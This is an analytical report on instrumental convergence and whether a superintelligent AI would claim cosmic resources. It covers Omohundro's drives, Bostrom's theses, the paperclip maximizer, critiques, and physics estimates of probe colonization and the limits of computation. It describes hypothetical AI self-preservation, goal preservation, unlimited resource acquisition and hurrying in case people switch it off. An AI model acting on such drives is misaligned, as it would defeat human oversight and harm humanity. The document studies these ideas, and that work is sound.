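# Would a superintelligent AI claim the stars? Instrumental convergence and cosmic resources

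## The argument and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because certain things help with almost any aim. Money is a familiar example, since a surgeon and a gambler can both use more of it. Since the 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea to machines much more capable than people. Some of them conclude that a superintelligent AI with almost any final goal would take over the planets, stars and galaxies within its reach, because matter and energy are useful for nearly everything.

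A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), because it was good only at chess.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. When someone buys a plane ticket to visit a sister, the visit is a final goal, or close to one, and the ticket is an instrumental goal. In this report, an AI wants an outcome if it chooses actions by how far it expects them to bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

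### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, asked what an AI able to redesign itself would be like. Omohundro, who ran a company trying to build such systems, based his answer on the rational agent of economics textbooks. This agent has beliefs about what its actions would lead to and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. For a chess program, the utility function might be the number of games it wins.

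Most AI systems of 2007 did not work like this, but Omohundro argued that advanced ones would, because departures from the model waste resources. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in a circle, wasting fuel and time. An AI that could inspect and rewrite itself would find and fix such flaws, and so would move toward economic rationality whatever its original design.

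This step is weaker than it looks. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pointed out that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone who can exploit them, and that it saves the effort of removing them. The rest of the argument does not require full rationality, though, only an AI that has goals and is good at pursuing them.

An AI needs physical resources to pursue any goal, because everything it does, including computation, takes time, space, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work). Omohundro described rational AIs as devices for converting resources into expected utility. He derived four "drives" that almost any goal would produce: the AI would use its resources more efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources, and look for new ways to turn them into utility.

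*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) defines drives narrowly, as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Nobody has to program them in. An AI with an explicit goal that conflicts with a drive can ignore the drive, but it loses opportunities by doing so.

The drive to acquire resources is the one that leads an AI into space. Omohundro told his audience that a programmer builds a chess machine and "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because space is where the resources are. He thought this would apply especially to a system with a long time horizon. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that there is reason to hurry, because whoever reaches a region first can use its resources for longer and keep others out.

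Omohundro's shortest version of the argument, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is that an agent that aims to play chess well should seek extra resources if they would improve its play. The argument depends almost entirely on whether more resources would help the agent achieve its goal. Omohundro allowed for "perverse" goals to which the drives do not apply, such as turning oneself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. Goals with built-in limits on resource use are a more serious exception, since many ordinary tasks have a natural stopping point. Omohundro mentioned such limits in 2007 as a possible countermeasure, but expected the pressure toward more resources to persist.

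### Bostrom's two theses

Most people now discuss the argument in the form Bostrom gave it in his 2012 paper. He separated two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could be superb at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

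The orthogonality thesis contradicts the common reassurance that a clever enough machine would see that its goal was silly and drop it. But the thesis only concerns which minds are possible. It doesn't estimate which goals real AIs will have, and Bostrom states in a note that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because achieving these would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and having more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He gives the example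 of filing a tax return, which is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies but not something we would say they have a drive to do.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, well-meaning programmers create it by making a mistake in the goal system, and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It is an extreme example of a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the example uses paperclips because people are very unlikely to build such an AI, and because paperclips, unlike a cure for cancer, stir no emotion.

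A paperclip maximizer gathers matter if and only if it expects to get more paperclips as a result. It does not need to value resources for their own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a separate desire for resources would even get in the way, since the AI might then hoard iron that it could have made into paperclips. The AI also would not dismantle a working paperclip factory for scrap while the factory still had clips to make.

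### From useful matter to a sphere of probes

Bostrom notes that people gather far more resources than they need to live, largely for status, mates and influence. He considers it entirely unwarranted, for two reasons, to infer that an AI with no society to impress would stop at some modest level, perhaps enough computers to run its own mind.

The value of a resource depends on what its owner can make of it. With mature technology, an AI could turn raw matter and energy into things that serve almost any goal, such as faster and longer-lasting computation, new lives or simulated civilizations, backup systems, and defenses. These projects could easily use up more than one planet.

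The other is that colonizing space would become far cheaper. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Once one probe works, its copies can continue the colonization, so Bostrom puts the cost of gradually colonizing a large part of the observable universe at the one-off cost of building and launching a single successful probe. Whether the engineering supports this estimate is a separate question. At that cost, even resources of marginal value would be worth collecting. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use them to plan better and to guard the planet more heavily.

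Bostrom's conclusion applies to a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he requires that it be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and he does not count a world government on Earth if independent space colonies or alien civilizations are within reach. He argues that an extremely wide range of final goals would give a superintelligent singleton the instrumental goal of acquiring unlimited resources. It would send probes in all directions, creating roughly "a sphere of expanding infrastructure centered on the originating planet". The sphere would grow at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of space put everything else out of reach.

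Bostrom's forecast of a sphere of probes applies only to a technologically mature AI that faces no rivals and no existing inhabitants. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn generic matter into something it can use. The same may be true for an agent with competitors of similar power, if they have already secured the accessible resources. A superintelligence that merely suspects other powerful superintelligences exist faces strategic considerations that, Bostrom writes, "we do not currently fully comprehend" and that may significantly change the forecast. His estimate of what expansion would require also assumes that no intelligent life already occupies the territory.

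### The premises, and a test for expansion

Taken apart, the argument has four premises.

1. The AI has a final goal, and it chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. More resources would serve the goal.
3. Acquiring those resources costs less than they are worth to the AI.
4. Nothing else the AI cares about outweighs the gain.

If all four premises are true of the next planet, the AI takes it. If they stay true however much the AI already has, it continues until it reaches physical limits. Premise 3 is mainly a matter of physics and engineering. Premise 2 depends on the shape of the goal, and premises 1 and 4 depend on what kind of AI people build. Good evidence for one premise is not evidence for the others, so a proof that probes could reach a billion galaxies would not show whether any AI will want to send them.

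Premises 2 and 3 combine into a test. Marginal utility is how much better off an agent is, by its own goals, with one more unit of resources. The AI should keep expanding as long as

marginal utility × added resources > cost + risk,

with both sides in units of the AI's own utility. The cost includes whatever else the AI could have done with the same material, and the risk is the loss it expects if things go wrong, for instance if the expansion provokes a rival. For many goals marginal utility falls as resources pile up, so for a large haul the AI has to add up the gain unit by unit.

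An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the comparison can be. Suppose a paperclip weighs one gram and a probe weighs a thousand tonnes, so that launching the probe uses enough material for a billion paperclips. Suppose also that the probe finds one planet with the mass of the Earth and turns a thousandth of it into about 6 × 10²⁴ clips. Even if the probe has only a one-in-a-million chance of working, the expected gain is about six billion times the number of clips given up. A paperclip maximizer's marginal utility never falls, since the next clip counts as much as the first. An AI that wanted a fixed number of clips and already had them would gain almost nothing from more resources, but that gain might still exceed the very small loss from launching a probe. Bostrom thinks it can, even for an AI told to make just 32 paperclips.

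The test should also account for delay. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate, so that a resource loses the same proportion of its value with each year of waiting. He argues that such an agent would never reach a date when expansion stopped being worthwhile, because discounting reduces the value of the resources used to launch a probe 100 million years from now by as much as it reduces the value of what the probe would gain, up to a constant factor. He is right, but that factor can be large, because the agent uses resources at launch and gains new ones only on arrival. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a gain that arrives a thousand years after launch counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of its face value. Discounting alone would give an impatient AI no reason to stop expanding once it had begun, but it might keep the AI from ever beginning.

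To show that an AI would acquire resources, one also has to show that no plan without the acquisition serves its goal better, not just that expanding beats doing nothing. In Arbital's example, paying $20,000 for a ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't do it if another seller wanted $400. For something as general as "acquire matter and energy", this is usually easy to show. The entry supposes that a paperclip maximizer could make 10⁵⁵ clips by the obvious method of spreading out and converting everything, so any plan to stay home would have to beat that figure. Narrower predictions, about which resources an AI would take or by what means, are much less certain.

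### Useful, sought, and sought without limit

People often conflate three claims: that resources would be useful to an AI, that the AI would seek them, and that it would seek them without limit. Bostrom himself moves from the first claim to the second in his statement of instrumental convergence. He writes that certain things would help with many goals, "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them.

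In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to that word. He calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behavior Goal Pursuit. He argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

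He grants the second premise but denies that the fourth follows without further argument. Bostrom's passage about probes supplies part of that argument, because it addresses the resources that expansion would require. Bostrom says little about competing values beyond a note allowing that a singleton might have a final value that requires it to leave some technology undeveloped. The paperclip maximizer is defined as having no other values, so its case doesn't need the missing argument. This makes it a clear example but a poor guide to AIs that care about more than one thing.

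Thorstad's third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would seek things like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. This differs from seeking resources without limit. An AI could seize the Earth without expanding into space, or fill the galaxy with probes while leaving the Earth to humans. Limitless expansion requires the test to come out positive at every scale, whereas catastrophe for humans requires only that the AI have a strong enough desire for something humans have.

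Defenders of instrumental convergence concede part of this. Arbital presents it as a claim about most possible goals, with exceptions, and expressly not as a forecast of what any laboratory will build, because developers might try to make an AI that does not gather resources, and might succeed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that the idea predicts much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its final goals. The paper makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and Bostrom's singleton is such an agent.

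## How much of the universe can be reached, and what the journey costs

Bostrom forecasts an ever-growing sphere of probes, assuming that colonizing space takes few resources once the technology exists. Checking this requires knowing how many galaxies a probe could ever reach and what resources it would take to send one. Cosmology gives a fairly solid estimate of the number of reachable galaxies, but the resources needed depend on machines that nobody has built.

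### The horizon

The expansion of space is accelerating. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group together, but the gaps between groups of galaxies keep growing. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, attributes the acceleration to dark energy, which fills all of space and never thins out. Ord (2021), who works out the consequences for travel in *The Edges of Our Universe*, finds that in the long run the gaps will double about every 12 billion years.

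Imagine a map that stretches along with space, so that each galaxy keeps its place on it. Light always moves at the same speed, but as the map stretches, a billion years of flight takes it across less and less of the map. With gaps doubling every 12 billion years, a light signal would cross about 8.7 billion light-years of the map (at today's scale) in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12, then 2.2 billion, and so on. The total creeps up toward 17.3 billion light-years and never passes it. In general, the limit is

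R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today into the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space compared with today. Ord's result is 16.5 billion light-years. It is a little lower than in the example because space is currently growing faster than its long-run rate.

This is the edge of the reachable universe for any technology that obeys known physics. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. We can see the others because their light set out long ago, but nothing that leaves here now will ever reach them.

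Slower travel greatly shrinks the reachable region. A craft that maintains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter.

The region from which anything can come back is smaller still. At light speed in both directions the limit is half the radius, or 8.2 billion light-years, which takes in about 2 billion galaxies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the full radius as a travel budget that the outward and return trips both draw on. If probes fly out at a fraction v of light speed and report home by radio, the farthest colony that home can ever hear from is at distance

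R₁ = vR / (1 + v).

An AI whose probes travel at half the speed of light could receive signals from them out to a third of the full reachable radius. If it wanted to bring matter home at the same speed, its probes could go only a quarter of that radius, a region containing about 300 million of the 20 billion galaxies Ord counts as reachable.

Olson calculates that if expansion is faster than about 26 percent of light speed, signals from most of the settled territory would never reach home. Near light speed, the share is seven eighths. This limits Bostrom's claim that an AI would harvest resources across the cosmos even if its goal concerned only one limited region of space. Such an AI would gain nothing from territory that could never signal home. A paperclip maximizer would still benefit from that territory because it values paperclips wherever they are.

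### A probe that can stop

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked whether a civilization could send a probe to every reachable galaxy from a single solar system. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, and they treated motive separately from engineering. They made two large assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated.

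The payload is a replicator, the part of a von Neumann probe that does the copying. Armstrong and Sandberg put its mass at 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms. They modeled it on the acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a large solar-powered tree that makes more acorns. As an upper bound they took 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas that relied on very conservative technology. The upper bound is nearly 17 million times the lower figure, and nobody knows how to build either machine.

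The replicator also has to stop when it arrives. Launch equipment can stay at home, but a probe that brakes by rocket has to carry its fuel the whole way. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed as

Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)],

where m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ the mass after it, and I the specific impulse, which measures how much push the rocket gets from each kilogram of fuel. For fusion, Armstrong and Sandberg use I/c = 0.0843. To stop from 80 percent of light speed, a fusion rocket then has to start out about 450,000 times as heavy as its payload. For a 30-gram replicator that comes to 13.6 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

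The required mass grows exponentially as the speed rises or the rocket becomes less efficient. A fusion-powered probe would have to weigh more than a billion tonnes to stop from 99 percent of light speed, so for that speed they switch to antimatter, which reduces the weight to 5 kilograms. Their slowest probe uses a fission rocket to stop from half the speed of light. It would weigh 31 tonnes if the reactor extracted 90 percent of the energy theoretically available from the fuel, and nearly 10,000 tonnes if it extracted half that much.

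Some ways of braking need less fuel. A probe might use a large magnetic field as a sail to push against the target galaxy's field, and the expansion of space slows any coasting object without using any fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg left both out of their fuel calculation, so the masses they calculated may be too high. But coasting also reduces range. Their half-light-speed probe gets only about 4 billion light-years, while a craft that kept its speed up would get twice as far.

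### Dust and spare probes

At these speeds, a grain of dust too small to see can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe survives anything up to the energy of a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of one and a half billionths of a gram carries that much. The number of probes that must set out for one to arrive, on average, is

N = exp(d · A · ρ),

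where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest targets, with a cross-section of one square centimeter, they get about 31 and decide to send 40. (Their text gives the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but the calculation requires gigaparsecs. A gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light-years.) Forty probes would not "guarantee" an arrival, as they put it. The chance that at least one gets through is about 73 percent, and raising it to 99 percent would take about 140.

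For the slower probes they send two per galaxy, again assuming a cross-section of one square centimeter. This is much harder to accept for a 15-tonne fusion probe, which at the density of water would be a needle 150 kilometers long. If the cross-section were one square meter instead, their dust model implies about 3,000 impacts of grenade strength on the way to the farthest galaxies. Sending more probes would not solve this, so each would need a shield. They mention that a light screen could fly ahead to ionize incoming grains, which a magnetic field on the probe would then deflect, but they do not include this in their estimate.

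Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. By their own formula, a probe traveling at 99 percent of light speed through ten times as much large-grained dust would still have a 97 percent chance of surviving a trip of 10 million light-years. This contradicts their statement that so much dust would make even getting beyond the Local Group problematic. The extra dust would instead rule out distant galaxies, since the farthest would need nearly 10¹⁵ probes each. Forty probes per galaxy would then be enough out to about 1.4 billion light-years, which cuts the number of targets from 4 billion to about 5 million. Probes could go farther by stopping to rebuild on the way, because each leg would need only its own spares.

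Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them, so Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun may not be feasible. They suggest staging posts thousands of light-years outside the Milky Way.

### Launching from the Sun

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching the probes with fixed equipment such as coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with magnetic coils, and assume that half of the energy ends up in the probe. The power would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Mercury would be taken apart to build the swarm.

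The dismantling produces the energy it needs, starting with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and half of the material can be made into collectors, which take five years to build and put in place. At these rates, the first square kilometer lifts about 33 kilograms a second, enough over five years for nearly 700 square kilometers of new collectors. Six such rounds would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, Mercury is used up in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. If each round yielded only a tenth as much, the job would still take less than 50 years.

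Heat is a more serious obstacle than yield. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the need to cool the planet's core but don't quantify it. If even a tenth of the energy in their scheme turned into heat at Mercury, the planet would have to glow hotter than the Sun's surface during those last four years to radiate it away. So 31 years is probably far too short. A longer construction time matters little for the launches, because they don't need the whole swarm. Collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's light could supply the energy for the fusion launches described below in about 700 years.

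The table below compares Armstrong and Sandberg's options, assuming a full swarm. The last two columns show how long the launches would use the swarm's entire output.

| Launch speed | Braking | Probe mass | Range (billion light-years) | Galaxies in range | Launch and fuel energy | Time, 30-gram replicator | Time, 500-tonne replicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of c | fission | 35 t | 4.0 | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
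| 80% of c | fusion | 15 t | 7.6 | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of c | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| 99% of c | none | 1 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probe masses assume the 30-gram replicator. The last row is for probes that rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies. The antimatter row understates the energy needed, because it counts only the fuel's mass-energy and assumes that factories make antimatter without any waste.

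The six hours in the paper's title apply to the fusion option. At 80 percent of light speed, a 15-tonne probe has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so the two probes for each galaxy need 1.8 × 10²¹ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The collectors deliver a third of that, and the launcher converts half of what they deliver into kinetic energy, which leaves 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. Launching the probes therefore takes about 28 microseconds of sunlight per galaxy, or six hours for all 762 million. The probes' total mass is less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's.

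A galaxy like the Milky Way gives off more than 10¹⁵ times as much energy every second as the Sun gives off in those 28 microseconds. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a billion, the trip would still yield many times the energy it used. The third premise of the argument, that resources are worth more to the AI than what it uses up to get them, therefore seems to hold for energy and material, provided that the machines can be built and the AI has a use for what they find.

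For an impatient AI, the wait could matter much more than the energy. Even at a discount rate of one part in ten million per year, a galaxy that takes 5 billion years to reach would be worth about 10²¹⁷ times less than the same galaxy today, and no galaxy contains enough resources to make up for that. The same AI would still find galaxies a few million light-years away well worth having.

### What a delay costs

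Each year, the edge of the reachable universe moves inward by about one light-year in comoving distance, which factors out cosmic expansion. On average, three more galaxies become unreachable each year, or about one in 5 billion of those still within reach. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable.

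Ord concludes that there is no great reason to rush, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom made the loss sound far more urgent by estimating how many lives the energy now going to waste could have supported. He assumed 10¹³ stars in our local supercluster, 10⁴² computer operations per second for each star, and 10¹⁷ operations per second to run a human mind, which gives about 10³⁸ potential lives lost for every century of delay. Yet he also argued that safety should come before speed, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

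The same reasoning applies to an AI with a resource-linear goal, for which twice the resources are worth twice as much. It would wait a thousand years to lower its risk of failure by one in a million. The receding galaxies alone give such an AI very little reason to hurry, so if it did hurry, the likely reason would be that a rival might get there first or that people might switch it off.

### The size of the endowment

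The "cosmic endowment" is Bostrom's term for everything that Earth-originating intelligence could ever use. In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) estimates that probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at 50 percent of the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 percent. If a tenth of the stars had a planet that was habitable or could be made so, and each such planet supported a billion people for a billion years, there would be room for around 10³⁵ human lives of a century each. With digital minds running on computers powered by Dyson spheres, the figure rises to at least 10⁵⁸. He assumes that no aliens have reached these stars first.

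These numbers are capacities rather than forecasts. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, points out that Bostrom meant them to be extremely conservative, since a billion people per star system is below almost every estimate of what the Earth alone can support. Newberry puts the expected number of future lives on the order of 10³⁰, after accounting for the chance that humanity never gets that far.

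Even the number of stars is uncertain by a factor of several hundred. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10²⁰, while Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³. Ord measures out to the light-speed limit and assumes more galaxies per volume of space than Armstrong and Sandberg do. He also cautions that 98 percent of matter is either dark matter, which we have little idea how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to collect.

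### What could upset the estimates

Even at the speed of light, it would take 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies and about 100 billion to get to 99 percent of them. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a probe inert enough to cross between stars could probably be made inert enough to cross between galaxies, because the only difference is a longer wait. But its rocket engine would have to work at the first attempt after a billion years in the cold. Shorter hops would help. Ord notes that a craft moving from one group of galaxies to the next needs to last only millions of years, and that self-repair and spare craft could help. Engineers have no experience with machines on either timescale.

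The horizon has become less certain since Ord wrote. Since 2024, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, have suggested that dark energy changes over time. Space Daily's *We tend to think dark energy has always pushed the universe outward* (2026) describes the 2025 data, combined with other measurements, as a hint that dark energy began to weaken about 4.5 billion years ago, though the signal falls short of physicists' standard for a discovery. Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) describes similar evidence from a catalog of almost 3,000 exploding stars. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, don't quite fit the standard model either. However, Space Daily's *In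 March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that DESI's signal appeared only when researchers combined several datasets, and that a 2026 result has shifted part of the evidence back toward constant dark energy.

Ord considered the alternatives using w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is exactly −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is finite. Above −1/3, the horizon disappears and a probe could in principle pass any number of galaxies, although most of the matter may have decayed by the time it arrives. Below −1, the expansion of space would eventually tear everything apart, down to atoms.

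Weakening dark energy would therefore tend to put more galaxies within reach. The exception is a universe that stops expanding and collapses, which Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a remote possibility. The horizon depends on how dark energy behaves over the next hundred billion years, but telescopes can measure only its behavior so far. Our ability to reach nearer galaxies depends on it much less. By Ord's figures, nearly 4 million galaxies lie within a billion light-years, and probes launched at 80 percent of light speed would reach them all in less than 1.5 billion years.

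## What extra matter and energy can be turned into

Reaching a galaxy helps an AI only if it can make something it wants from what it finds there. In the test for expansion, marginal utility is therefore two factors multiplied together:

marginal utility = (extra output from one more unit of resources) × (value to the AI of each extra unit of output).

Output is whatever the AI wants, such as paperclips, happy minds or theorems. The first factor, how much output extra resources yield, depends on physics and on the kind of output. The second, how much the AI values extra output, depends on its utility function. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make as many from its tenth star as from its first, so the first factor doesn't fall, but the second is close to zero after the 32nd clip. Another AI might value every further step of one long calculation but find that more hardware doesn't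 speed it up. For that AI, the second factor is high and the first is zero.

For solid objects, the first factor depends on having the right material. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that planets and other solid matter have about one seven-hundredth of the mass of the stars in a supercluster, a region of galaxy clusters 326 million light-years across. An AI that could work only with solids would get far less out of each galaxy than one that could mine stars.

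Most of the literature measures output in computation, because minds, simulations, plans and proofs all need it. Sandberg and colleagues treat information processing and storage as a rough measure of almost any kind of value.

### The physical limits of computation

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The information about its old value has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy this takes:

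E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. The coldest thing widely available today is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, at 2.7 kelvin. At that temperature the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 2.7 × 0.693, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so one joule can erase almost 4 × 10²² bits. At room temperature each erasure takes about 110 times as much.

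Working near the minimum requires a lot of space. To radiate the Sun's entire output even at 10 kelvin, a spherical computer would need a radius about 1,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann wrongly guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off this much heat. An operation that can be run backward, such as swapping 0 and 1, need not waste any energy in principle, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such operations are enough for any computation. But real computers make errors, and correcting an error requires erasing information, so an ideal computer would use up energy mainly in proportion to its errors.

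Lloyd also calculated how fast a computer could run. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. His "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. If all of its mass were converted to energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

Nobody is likely to build Lloyd's laptop, since its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require the laptop to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. For ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's limit is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. Even at that rate, a hundred kilograms would match the 10⁴² operations per second that Bostrom assumed for an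 entire star in *Astronomical Waste*.

The estimates differ enormously, but Lloyd's speed limit is always proportional to energy. Spreading the same energy over more logic gates makes each gate slower and leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged. The millionth star would therefore add as many raw operations as the first.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's bound falls as temperature falls, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that an AI or a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible should collect resources early and use them very late. They call this aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot summer, and proposed it to explain why we see no aliens.

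In their model, the background temperature falls exponentially for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a floor of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin set by the cosmic horizon. Each joule could then be used to erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Converting the Earth's whole mass to energy at that point would provide enough for about a hundred times as many erasures as the whole observable universe could power now.

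The full 10³⁰-fold gain would be hard to achieve, because at the lowest temperatures a computer the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to run at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, which the background radiation will reach in about 270 billion years. By Landauer's formula, the gain at that temperature is about 270 million-fold.

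Waiting multiplies the computation an AI can get from the matter and energy it already holds, so an AI that always wants more computation has as much reason as before to double its territory. It also has to take the territory early, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. An AI that needs only a certain amount of computation could wait instead of taking more territory. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that many civilizations might stay at home and wait for this reason, though they would risk a more expansive neighbor arriving first.

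If a superintelligent AI can eventually turn matter into energy, lost starlight gives it little reason to hurry. By one estimate, a typical star radiates away less than 0.07 percent of its mass over its whole life. An AI limited to ordinary fusion would lose much more by letting the stars burn.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the claim that one has to wait. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the disorder from an erased bit goes into the background radiation, but Bennett and colleagues point out that it can go into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be.

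Take a hot rock and a cold rock. Heat flowing from one to the other can drive an engine, and the engine can erase bits by pushing their disorder into the cold rock. This works until the two rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits the rocks can erase is

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is their entropy (a measure of disorder) at the start and S_max is the most they could have with the same energy. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so nothing is gained by waiting.

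Bennett and colleagues argue that waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all accessible matter and used up all the order in it. Until then, even burned-out matter is useful. A civilization could build it into a large empty box, which would fill with radiation as cold as the sky, and use the box as the cold side of an engine. The waste heat would stay in the box, where the civilization could still exploit it once the sky was colder. They conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to seize as much of it as possible, including the inert parts.

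Bennett and colleagues seem to be right about the physics. Sandberg and colleagues had accepted that something other than energy could be used for erasures, but they assumed that it would usually have to be made first. But a universe of hot stars in cold space already has an enormous supply of it. Both papers use simplified models, though, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might invalidate both arguments.

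Both papers imply that an AI that wants as much computation as possible should take galaxies now, though they disagree about whether it should then leave them idle. Staying home also remains an option. After using up the order in its own planet, an AI could wait for the sky to cool and run on the leftover heat. In Bennett and colleagues' model, the number of bits it could then erase is inversely proportional to the final temperature.

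### Output that adds up and output that has to stay connected

Paperclips, minds that live separate lives, and calculations that don't need one another's results all add up no matter how far apart they are. For output like this, twice as many galaxies yield twice as much, out to the edge of the reachable universe.

Other kinds of output, such as a single mind or a body of knowledge that everyone shares, exist only if their parts can exchange signals, which take longer to travel between parts that are farther apart. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth, and in that time each bit in Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer could change about 4 × 10¹³ times. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, adding matter can slow the work down by spreading the machine out. Lloyd notes that a smaller computer is better for such calculations.

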